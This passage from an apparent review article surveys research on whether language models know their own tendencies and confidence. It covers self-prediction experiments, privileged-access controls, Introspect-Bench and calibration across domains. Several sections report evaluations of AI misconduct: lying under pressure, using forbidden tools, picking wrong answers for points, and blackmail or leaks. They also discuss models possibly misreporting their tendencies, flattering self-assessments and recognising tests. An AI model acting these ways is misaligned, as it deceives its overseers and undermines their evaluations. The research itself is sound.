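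Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulating repeated measurements, and they exclude any combination of model and behaviour whose estimated ceiling is below about 0.71. These estimates are probably too high, because the simulations start from measured rates that already include some chance variation.

### Models trained to predict their own replies

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower skill, predicting the reply to a single prompt. They first released the work in October 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old, but later researchers still use their method.

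A model given the words "Near the summits of Mount" might continue with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model what the second character of its reply to that prompt would be. If its reply would be "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They asked about a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore that the question was hypothetical and just respond to the prompt. They also asked whether a number the model gave would be even, and whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

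Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B.

A model could improve in this way just by learning patterns from the examples. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's replies, predicted them with 31.8% accuracy, 17 points below Llama's own score. Llama, trained on GPT-4o's replies, reached 36.6%, 13 points below GPT-4o's own score. Since each model was better at predicting itself, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of data doesn't explain GPT-4o's result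 either, because its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier applied the same kind of control to predictions of correct answers and also found a slight advantage.

The trained models were also better calibrated. Suppose a model asked to continue a list of animals writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, so a calibrated model should predict "a" in 70% of its answers to the hypothetical question. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the frequencies. Llama's average deviation fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training to predict another model. This is striking because the training examples contained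 only the most likely reply to each prompt, with no information about how likely it was. Llama improved less on other properties.

In another test, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's reply had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. For questions about the ethical stance of its choice, the figures were 76% and 24%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

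The advantage did not extend to longer or more complex behaviour. In their 2024 preprint, Binder and colleagues report that models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their reply. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer under pressure from the user with 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

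Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its reply internally and then works out the property it was asked about, which would explain why short replies are easier to predict. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such a simulation need not involve any monitoring of the model's own states. Similarity may be a simpler explanation for the advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and predicted themselves no better than expected from this similarity effect.

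### Later tests with a second model

Later studies that compared a model with an outsider disagree. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to look for the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function returns. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

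The researchers trained models to say whether an edit would change their behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 points and no if it shifted it by 15 or less. Training helped considerably, even on conversations from a source not seen in training. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were both trained on both models' behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation, did about as well as the trained models. General knowledge of how language models react to prompts seems to have been enough to make these predictions.

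*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage with a different method. The researchers had models explain their own behaviour and measured how much the explanations helped to predict what the models would do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its private reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, showed it too.

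### Nine behaviours and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar's September 2026 study is the broadest test of whether models know their general tendencies. It covers nine evaluations and 12 model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. The researchers compared 15 ways of predicting the measured rates. They chose the settings on one part of the data and scored the predictions once on the rest.

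In the simplest method, the researchers described a kind of situation and asked the model how often it would act in a certain way. In another, which gives the model more information, they showed it the exact test items, asked for a prediction on each, and averaged up to 20 predictions per condition. As a control, they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also predicted each model's rates from the average measured rates of the other models. The table gives the correlations between these predictions and measured behaviour.

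| Behaviour | Itself, from a description | Itself, shown the items | AI agents in general, shown the items | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Giving in to a user who is wrong | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
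| Choosing a wrong answer for more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| **Average** | **0.04** | **0.24** | **0.28** | **0.53** |

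Direct self-reports were nearly useless. Seeing the items helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, and the upper end of the 95% interval is an advantage of only 0.03 for the self-question.

Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to sycophancy, whatever the subject. Because its predictions didn't vary, their correlation with its behaviour couldn't be calculated. After it saw the items, the correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the other models' average.

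Other comparisons also found little evidence that the models knew themselves. Each model predicted its own behaviour on the items, but the average of the other models' predictions about themselves matched that behaviour better than its own prediction did (0.35 against 0.24). Averaging cancels some individual errors, so this comparison favours the group. A fairer comparison, which scored each model's predictions against one model's behaviour at a time, found a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

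An earlier sign of self-knowledge did not appear in the final data. In the data used to choose settings, models' answers fitted their own behaviour better than other models' by 0.21 for forbidden tools and 0.17 for exam accuracy. The researchers wrote down in advance that they expected this pattern to hold, but the differences in the final data were −0.11 and 0.03.

Models showed no special ability to use their own records either. When the researchers showed a model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. The analyst might be better at such predictions in general, so the researchers also had six models predict from one another's records. On average, they predicted no better from their own record than from another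 model's.

One result is consistent with a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for what the other models' behaviour predicted, answers based on the items still correlated at 0.12 with the remaining differences, mainly in demographic bias and sycophancy. But a careful reading of the items could also produce this correlation, by picking up details that the other models' average doesn't reflect.

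### How much there was to know

A model can't show knowledge of itself in an evaluation where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, for instance, the other models account for 44% of the reliable variation and 56% is specific to the model.

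The estimated model-specific share of the variation is only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, and about 10% for choosing a wrong answer to earn more points. It is 76% for demographic bias and about 97% for breaking airline policy. These figures are upper limits, since a model may be unable to report some of the variation. If the noise ceilings are too high, the shares are too, because the formula then counts luck as model-specific behaviour.

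So the results for exam accuracy provide almost no evidence about self-knowledge. Airline policy leaves the most for a model to know about itself, but each model had only seven conditions in the final test, and it saw just the start of an interaction that could run to 40 steps. Demographic bias is a better test, because a large share of the behaviour is specific to each model and the items contain everything the model needs for its decision. On that test, asking a model about itself and asking it about AI agents in general produced equally good predictions.

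### A bias in the model's favour

Naming the model did change the level of its predictions. In the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 points when given only a description and 9 points when shown the items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 points with only a description and 2 points with the items. General caution about giving high numbers would not produce this reversal.

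The next table compares five methods over all nine evaluations, with errors in percentage points.

| | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, from a description | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| Itself, shown the items | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

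Asking models about AI agents in general removes most of the bias, because predictions that are too high offset others that are too low, but the typical error stays about the same size. A self-flattering answer can also be the more accurate one. For choosing a wrong answer to get a higher score, models' descriptions of themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their descriptions of AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

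Much of the understatement came from answers of exactly zero. In the data used to choose settings, these made up 72% of the six smaller models' answers about themselves, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. More explicit questions could lead to more zeros. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave an average rate of 75% for choosing the higher-scoring option, but zero when the question described this as picking a wrong answer for points.

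A model might deliberately misreport its tendencies. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They asked the smaller models how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, but not which ones, once with the sensitive behaviour on the list and once without it. The difference between the two counts gives the predicted rate of the sensitive behaviour without the model having to admit to it. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. Asking the models which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour worked better, with a correlation of 0.22. The researchers caution that their methods can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

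Larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation for the frontier models' self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models', but the interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, is too wide to rule out a real improvement. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their behaviour from the items, but it helped them at least as much with questions about AI agents in general.

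The researchers also had to exclude some frontier models from some evaluations, nine combinations in all, because the model never showed the behaviour. These models may have recognised that they were being tested, but the study could not check this.

### What fine-tuning changes

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own measured rates of answering yes. Each training question showed a few example items and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer yes to. They then tested the models on 40 new categories, asking them to predict their bias toward saying yes, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when "yes" affirms it than when "no" does.

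All four models predicted their own behaviour better after training. The correlation between predictions and behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B and from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the training also changed the behaviour, by an average of 5 points for Gemma and 27 for Llama, so testers have to measure it again afterwards. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say Llama is the model that partly describes its old behaviour, but by their figures Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better (0.93 against 0.74).

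Fine-tuning can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. The correlation between the other models' average, which does not use Gemma's self-reports, and Gemma's behaviour also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma now behaved more like them. That leaves a gain of about 0.29 that might reflect self-knowledge. The training did not consistently improve predictions of exam accuracy or sycophancy.

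### A single reply and a general tendency

Binder and colleagues' findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because predicting one reply is a different task from predicting a rate across situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by training four models on 30,000 examples of single replies, using Binder and colleagues' method. The table shows results before and after training. The last two columns give average correlations with measured rates.

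| | Accuracy on single replies | Rates predicted from a description | Rates predicted from the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

The models became much better at predicting single replies but hardly any better at predicting their tendencies. This confirms that self-prediction can be trained, but without a second model for comparison, it doesn't replicate the finding that a model has an advantage in predicting itself.

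Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. When a model reads a prompt, it already computes what it needs to start its reply, so training only has to connect that information to the answer about itself. No single prompt makes it compute how often it would give in to users across a hundred chemistry questions. To find that rate by simulation, it would have to work through many conversations, including the users' objections, and count how often it gave in. Fine-tuning can teach it the rate for a familiar family of questions, but this is a learned fact that doesn't carry over to other behaviours.

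The explanation fits self-reports from a description better than it fits predictions from the items. For the item predictions, the researchers asked about one item at a time and did the averaging themselves, so a model that could simulate its response to each item should have had an advantage. The kind of behaviour may matter too. A model gives in to a user in its second reply, after the user objects to its first, and Binder and colleagues also found no self-advantage in predicting this behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar propose having a model write out its response to each item before making its prediction, which would show whether models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted.

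## Whether a good score shows knowledge of oneself

An experienced teacher can look at an exam question and estimate that a pupil has an 80% chance of getting it right. Such estimates may be well calibrated, but they come from knowing exam questions and pupils in general. A language model could arrive at its confidence in the same way. It might give itself a lower chance on integrals than on linear equations because nearly everyone finds integrals harder, or it might read its finished answer and judge how plausible it looks. Any competent observer could do either, so a good score might show only that the model is a good judge of questions and answers.

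"Privileged access" is philosophers' term for a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to watch you or ask. For a language model, privileged access would mean having information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs doesn't have.

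As a control, a tester can give a second model the same question and the same record of the first model's past results, then check whether it predicts the first model's success equally well. If it does, the score doesn't require privileged access. Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2022 and found that one of their two models had a slight advantage in predicting its own success. Binder and colleagues later applied the same idea to predictions of behaviour.

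### Predicting another model's exam results

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025 and since extended to larger models, reports the most extensive version of this control for correct answers. Models wrote out full answers to questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and a judge model with the answer key marked them. The researchers then fine-tuned a predictor on about 10,000 marked examples from one model and tested it on about 3,500 new ones. The predictor's confidence was the probability it gave to the word "yes" when asked whether the named model was right.

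In one design, the predictor saw only the question, so it had to forecast whether the model would succeed. In the other, it also saw the model's full response. The table compares each model's predictions about itself with predictions about it from a model of similar size.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy: itself | Accuracy: other model | AUROC: itself | AUROC: other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
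| **Question only** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 69.0% | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7% | 73.1% | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.6% | 78.2% | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.1% | 82.8% | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| **Question and response** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 75.1% | 0.775 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 76.1% | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 0.788 | 0.875 |
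| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.6% | 84.4% | 0.838 | 0.784 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will answer correctly. When predictions are based only on the question, the accuracies in each row differ by less than one point.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because always predicting "yes" for Llama 3 70B would be right 78.3% of the time, at least as often as the trained question-only predictors. In the question-only design, AUROC averages 0.742 for self-prediction and 0.731 for prediction by the other model. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.01, so the difference could easily be chance, although a very small advantage for self-prediction is still possible.

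Seeing the response helped all the predictors, and it helped most when the predictor was strong in the subject. Qwen2.5 72B judged Llama 3 70B's answers much better than Llama did. Within one family, too, Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, and the larger Gemma 3 27B judged them with 83.1%. A model that gets a fact wrong will tend to repeat the error when it checks its answer, so another model that is stronger in the subject has a clear advantage.

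Fine-tuning might have hidden an existing self-advantage, so the researchers also tested five small models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor of all five. Mistral 7B was worse at predicting its own results (AUROC 0.633) than the other four models were (0.736 to 0.844).

### A predictor trained on eight models' records

If models have no special knowledge of themselves, one predictor could learn from many models' results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on answers from eight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, each answer marked right or wrong. For all eight models, this general predictor beat the predictor trained on that model's answers alone, by an average of 2.2 points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC.

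The general predictor also did better than the models' own confidences, which were measured by asking each model whether its answer was right. For Llama 3 70B, the general predictor had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.200 and 0.584 for Llama's own confidence. It also worked on models whose records it had never seen. For Qwen3 32B, its ECE was 0.029, against 0.074 for the model's own confidence, and its AUROC was slightly higher (0.877 against 0.861).

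These comparisons are less fair than the ones in the table. The general predictor was trained on marked answers, while the models gave their own confidences without such training. It was also trained on about eight times as many marked answers as a predictor trained on one model. The result matters in practice, because a user can get better probabilities from a small outside model than from a large model's own report, but it is weaker evidence that the large model lacks self-knowledge.

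The general predictor used some information about individual models. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen letter, removing the answering model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. A predictor trained on a single model reached only 74.5%, so part of the general predictor's advantage came from knowledge that applies to many models.

The study covers open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, well below today's leading systems. Its main data also come from exam questions, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that on such questions there is little for a model to know that is true only of itself.

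### Questions that only one model gets right

When two models get mostly the same questions right and wrong, one model's knowledge of itself can be mistaken for knowledge of the other. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and each alone is right on another 10. If B knew exactly which questions it would get right, and gave the same list as its prediction for A, it would be correct about A on 80 questions.

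In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened in earlier comparisons. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. They trained probes on a model's activations as it read a question, to predict whether that model or another would answer correctly. Over all the questions, probes on a model's own activations did not reliably predict its correctness better than probes on another model's activations.

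The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage. The researchers think this is because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself, which any model can assess.

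The advantage is small. With the larger Qwen3 32B added to the comparison, the gain in AUROC on two of the factual sets was between 0.015 and 0.034. On one of these sets, the published figures for Gemma 2 9B imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for its own activations and 0.50 for the best outside ones, so neither was much better than chance.

The selection of questions also puts predictions about A from B's activations at a disadvantage. In this subset, A is wrong whenever B is right, so any information in B's activations about B's own chances is misleading about A's. The measured gap therefore overstates how much more A's activations reveal. But this disadvantage exists only if B's activations contain information specific to B, so the result is still evidence that models carry some information specific to themselves.

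The study did not test the confidence that a model states in words. Miao and Ungar found that this stated confidence may reflect little of the information in the model's activations.

### Stricter conditions for introspection

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard than outperforming one particular outsider. They count a process as introspection only if it tells a system about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to Comşa and Shanahan's looser definition, which counts an accurate report as introspection if the internal state caused it.

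Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer, and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer and reported the same thing.

One experiment tested whether models could judge their own temperature setting, which controls randomness. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Their answer was nearly always "high" when they had been told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when they had been told to write a factual one. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model given the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

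Confidence can fail the same test, since another model may be better at telling which of a model's answers are right. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.717. Qwen3 8B, which costs about as much to run, reached 0.819 on Llama's answers.

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense:

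- **Privileged access:** the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation:** the report must come from a representation of another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". The underlying state can't simply produce the report directly.

A language model uses its internal states in everything it does. When it labels a film review as negative, it computes the label from its activations, but nobody would call this introspection about its representation of the review. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without representing the state as a state of the system.

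To test the first condition, they re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. They trained simple classifiers that saw only the initial representations of the input words, before the network had processed them in context. These classifiers predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better. When they scrambled the labels that defined the activation pattern, so that the pattern no longer corresponded to the meaning of the text, the models were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

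*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses a different control. An Anthropic researcher added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", directly into a model's processing. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. The input text contained no trace of the concept, so naming it required the model to have privileged access to its internal state. But a model might only be noticing that something is odd.

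Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that changed the prompt instead of the activations, telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could detect injected concepts, often reported an injection on these trials too. They still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a possible answer. A general sensitivity to odd situations is enough to explain these results, though they don't rule out introspection.

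*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the process behind such reports in Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to the injected pattern and suppress other features that normally make the model answer "no". Under several differently worded prompts, the model never reported a pattern when none had been injected, and no single direction in its activations explained the effect. The process is therefore more complicated than a bias toward saying "yes". But a complex mechanism that only detects anomalies could still have this structure, and it is not known whether any part of the circuit represents the model's state as its own.

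A calibration score alone cannot satisfy the second condition. If a model has weak evidence that a review is negative, that weakness can lower its confidence directly, without the model representing that it is unsure. The ideal observer in signal detection theory works this way, and it can be perfectly calibrated.

### Self-knowledge without a private view

These conditions assume that self-knowledge means inspecting one's own states, and some philosophers reject this view even for people. Singh and colleagues distinguish two families of theory. In one, a mind knows its states through an inner sense or through thoughts about its own thoughts. In the other, it knows them indirectly. Peter Carruthers holds that people infer their own attitudes in the same way that they infer other people's. Alex Byrne defends a "transparent" procedure, in which you find out whether you believe something by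 considering whether it is true.

On the inferential view, a model that predicts its success from its past results knows something about itself, even if others could draw the same conclusion from the same record. People know their own height in this way, from a measurement anyone could take. A model's failure to beat an outside predictor therefore shows that its self-knowledge is not private, but not that it has none.

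The transparent view makes it hard to separate judging the question from judging oneself. If someone asks whether you know the capital of Mongolia, you think about Mongolia and see whether a name comes to mind. You are thinking about the world, but the result depends on what you in particular have learned. A model that tries to recall an answer before stating its confidence would be doing something similar, and its confidence should be best where its knowledge differs from other models'. Ashuach and colleagues found roughly this pattern in activations, with a small advantage on facts and none in mathematics.

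Singh and colleagues accept that a model could meet the inferential standard more easily. They criticize claims that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own hidden states.

For practical purposes, a calibrated probability is useful whatever its source. Someone deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how often answers with that confidence are wrong, and can ignore how the system arrived at the number. Xiao and colleagues tested this use by letting a system withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. When they limited errors to 5% of the answers given, Llama 3 70B could answer considerably more questions with their general predictor than with its own confidence.

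The source of a confidence estimate affects what the estimate adds and when it can be trusted. If an outside model gives equally good probabilities, the system's own report adds nothing the user couldn't get elsewhere. An estimate based only on how hard a question is for a typical system will also miss a particular system's weaknesses. Suppose an update damages only a model's ability to read tables. A model that judges by general difficulty would keep stating 90% on table questions, while one that monitored its own processing might lower its estimate before anyone had collected new data on its accuracy.

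### Introspect-Bench

Some researchers report that current models do have privileged access, although a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall results mixed. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a benchmark called Introspect-Bench to test whether models know their own policy, meaning the probabilities with which they produce each possible reply. It has 796 items of four kinds:

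- **Word prediction:** the model predicts a particular word of its reply, such as the third, without writing the reply.
- **Ethical dilemmas:** the model predicts the probabilities it would give to two actions after reasoning step by step.
- **Prompt recognition:** the model sees a text it wrote and picks the prompt that led to it from several paraphrases.
- **Clue giving:** the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

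The researchers compared each model's predictions about itself with other models' predictions about it. Self-prediction was better on average (*p* = 0.021). If it had no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

This comparison is weaker evidence of privileged access than it could have been. The researchers did not train the other models on the target's past replies, so these outsiders lacked information that Xiao and colleagues gave theirs. They also chose tasks on which models' replies differ widely. A model can sometimes guess the third word of its own story just by guessing in its own style, but an outsider will struggle to do so. Similarity alone could explain the model's advantage, as it could in the results of Binder and colleagues.

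The clue-giving task has the same weakness. If a model associates "trunk" with "elephant", it will give "trunk" as a clue for "elephant" and guess "elephant" from that clue. The two copies succeed because they share associations, and neither needs any knowledge of its own workings.

Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for its immediate view of each ethical dilemma and for a prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning. The prediction was much closer to the eventual conclusion than the immediate view was. They measured the distance between the eventual probabilities *p* and the predicted ones *q* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero if they are identical and grows quickly when *q* is extreme and wrong.

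A model can do well on this measure just by making cautious predictions. Suppose its immediate view gives option A 95%, it predicts that it will give 75% after reasoning, and it then gives 60%. The divergence is 0.56 for the immediate view and 0.05 for the prediction, but a constant prediction of 50% would do better than both, at 0.02. Comparing GPT-5.2's predictions with a constant 50% would show whether it could predict where its reasoning would lead or had just become less extreme.

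The benchmark provides little evidence about second-order computation. A model could predict the third word of its reply by simulating the reply, which Singh and colleagues count as privileged access but not as second-order computation.

Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3 32B. One late layer spread its attention over more of the text when the prompt asked the model to predict its future conclusion than when it asked for an immediate view. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate-view run accounted for 23.9% of the change in the model's preference. But the two prompts are worded differently, and attending to more of a dilemma's text could change a model's preference even if the model knows nothing about itself.

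In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B to begin its replies with randomly chosen words. The model could then predict these words when asked what its first word would be, although it had not been trained on such questions. Because each question included the original prompt, the model may simply have repeated the word it had learned to produce after that prompt.

Introspect-Bench therefore gives suggestive evidence of privileged access on some tasks and almost no evidence of second-order computation. None of its tasks requires a model to predict whether it will be right, so even a firm result would not show that the model's stated confidence relies on the ability being tested.

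### Rival explanations and their controls

The table lists ways a system could score well on a test of confidence or self-prediction without introspecting, with a control for each. The control that uses questions about AI systems in general comes from Blandfort and Pawar.

| How the system could score well | Control |
|---|---|
| It states its overall success rate every time | Measure discrimination, and compare its Brier score with that of a constant confidence |
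| It checks whether a finished answer looks right | Ask before the attempt, with hidden reasoning switched off |
| It judges how hard a question is for models in general | Train another model on the same record, and compare the two where the models' results differ |
| It has memorised facts about its past behaviour | Change the behaviour, and check whether the predictions change with it |
| It describes what AI systems usually do | Ask the same question about AI systems in general, and predict from other models' measured behaviour |
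| It picks up clues from text it has written | Show the same prompt and text to another model |
| It is simply more capable than the outsider | Have each model predict both itself and the other |
| It guesses in its own style, which the outsider doesn't share | Include outsiders that closely resemble it, and train them on its replies |
| It responds to features of the input | Train a simple classifier on the input alone |
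| It notices that something is unusual | Add trials that change only the prompt |
| Its ordinary processing produces the report directly | No comparison of scores is enough; researchers need evidence about the internal mechanism |

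## Measuring miscalibration across a domain boundary

A calibration score applies only to the kind of questions it was measured on. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, define calibration with respect to a particular data distribution and say that a change of distribution usually destroys it. So a system with an excellent score on chemistry questions may mislead a user who asks it about law. To find out, a tester has to sort the questions into domains and check how often answers with the same stated confidence are correct in each.

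### Three kinds of calibration

Let *a*(*p*, *d*) be the accuracy at confidence *p* in domain *d*. It is the share of true claims among those in *d* to which the system gave confidence *p*. Three definitions follow:

- Within-domain calibration means that *a*(*p*, *d*) = *p* at every confidence level the system uses in *d*.
- Pooled calibration means that the average of *a*(*p*, *d*) over all domains equals *p*, where each domain's weight is its share of the answers given at confidence *p*.
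- Cross-boundary calibration between domains A and B means that *a*(*p*, A) = *a*(*p*, B) at every level the system uses in both.

A system that is calibrated within every domain is also calibrated when the domains are pooled. It also has cross-boundary calibration, meaning that a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy in every domain. Neither pooled nor cross-boundary calibration alone guarantees calibration within each domain. If claims at 80% confidence are true 70% of the time in both A and B, the system has cross-boundary calibration but is overconfident in both domains. This error is fairly harmless because a user can correct it with one rule for both. Pooled calibration without cross-boundary calibration is more dangerous because the overall numbers look right and no single rule can correct the errors in both domains.

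Measuring cross-boundary calibration also requires the system to state some of the same confidence levels in both domains. If it states 90% only in A and 60% only in B, the tester has no shared level to compare and can measure only calibration within each domain.

### How opposite errors cancel

Suppose a system gives 100 answers in each of two domains and states 80% confidence in all of them.

| | Correct | Signed gap | ECE |
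|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 95 of 100 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Domain B | 65 of 100 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pooled | 160 of 200 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration is perfect when the two domains are pooled, but answers given with 80% confidence are correct 95% of the time in A and 65% of the time in B, a difference of 30 percentage points. Finer confidence bins would not reveal this difference, because every answer in this example has the same confidence and only the domain labels distinguish the two groups.

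The perfect score also depends on the mix of questions. At 80% confidence, the same system would be right 72.5% of the time for a user who takes three quarters of their questions from B, and 65% of the time for a user who works only in B.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. The model could be systematically underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet perfectly calibrated overall.

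*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a program that predicts early on whether an agent will succeed, and pooling the results hid errors of this kind. After a correction for how often agents succeeded, the program's two pooled calibration gaps were 0.017 and 0.042, but three of the smaller groups included in those figures had gaps of 0.11 to 0.14.

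### Choosing a measure

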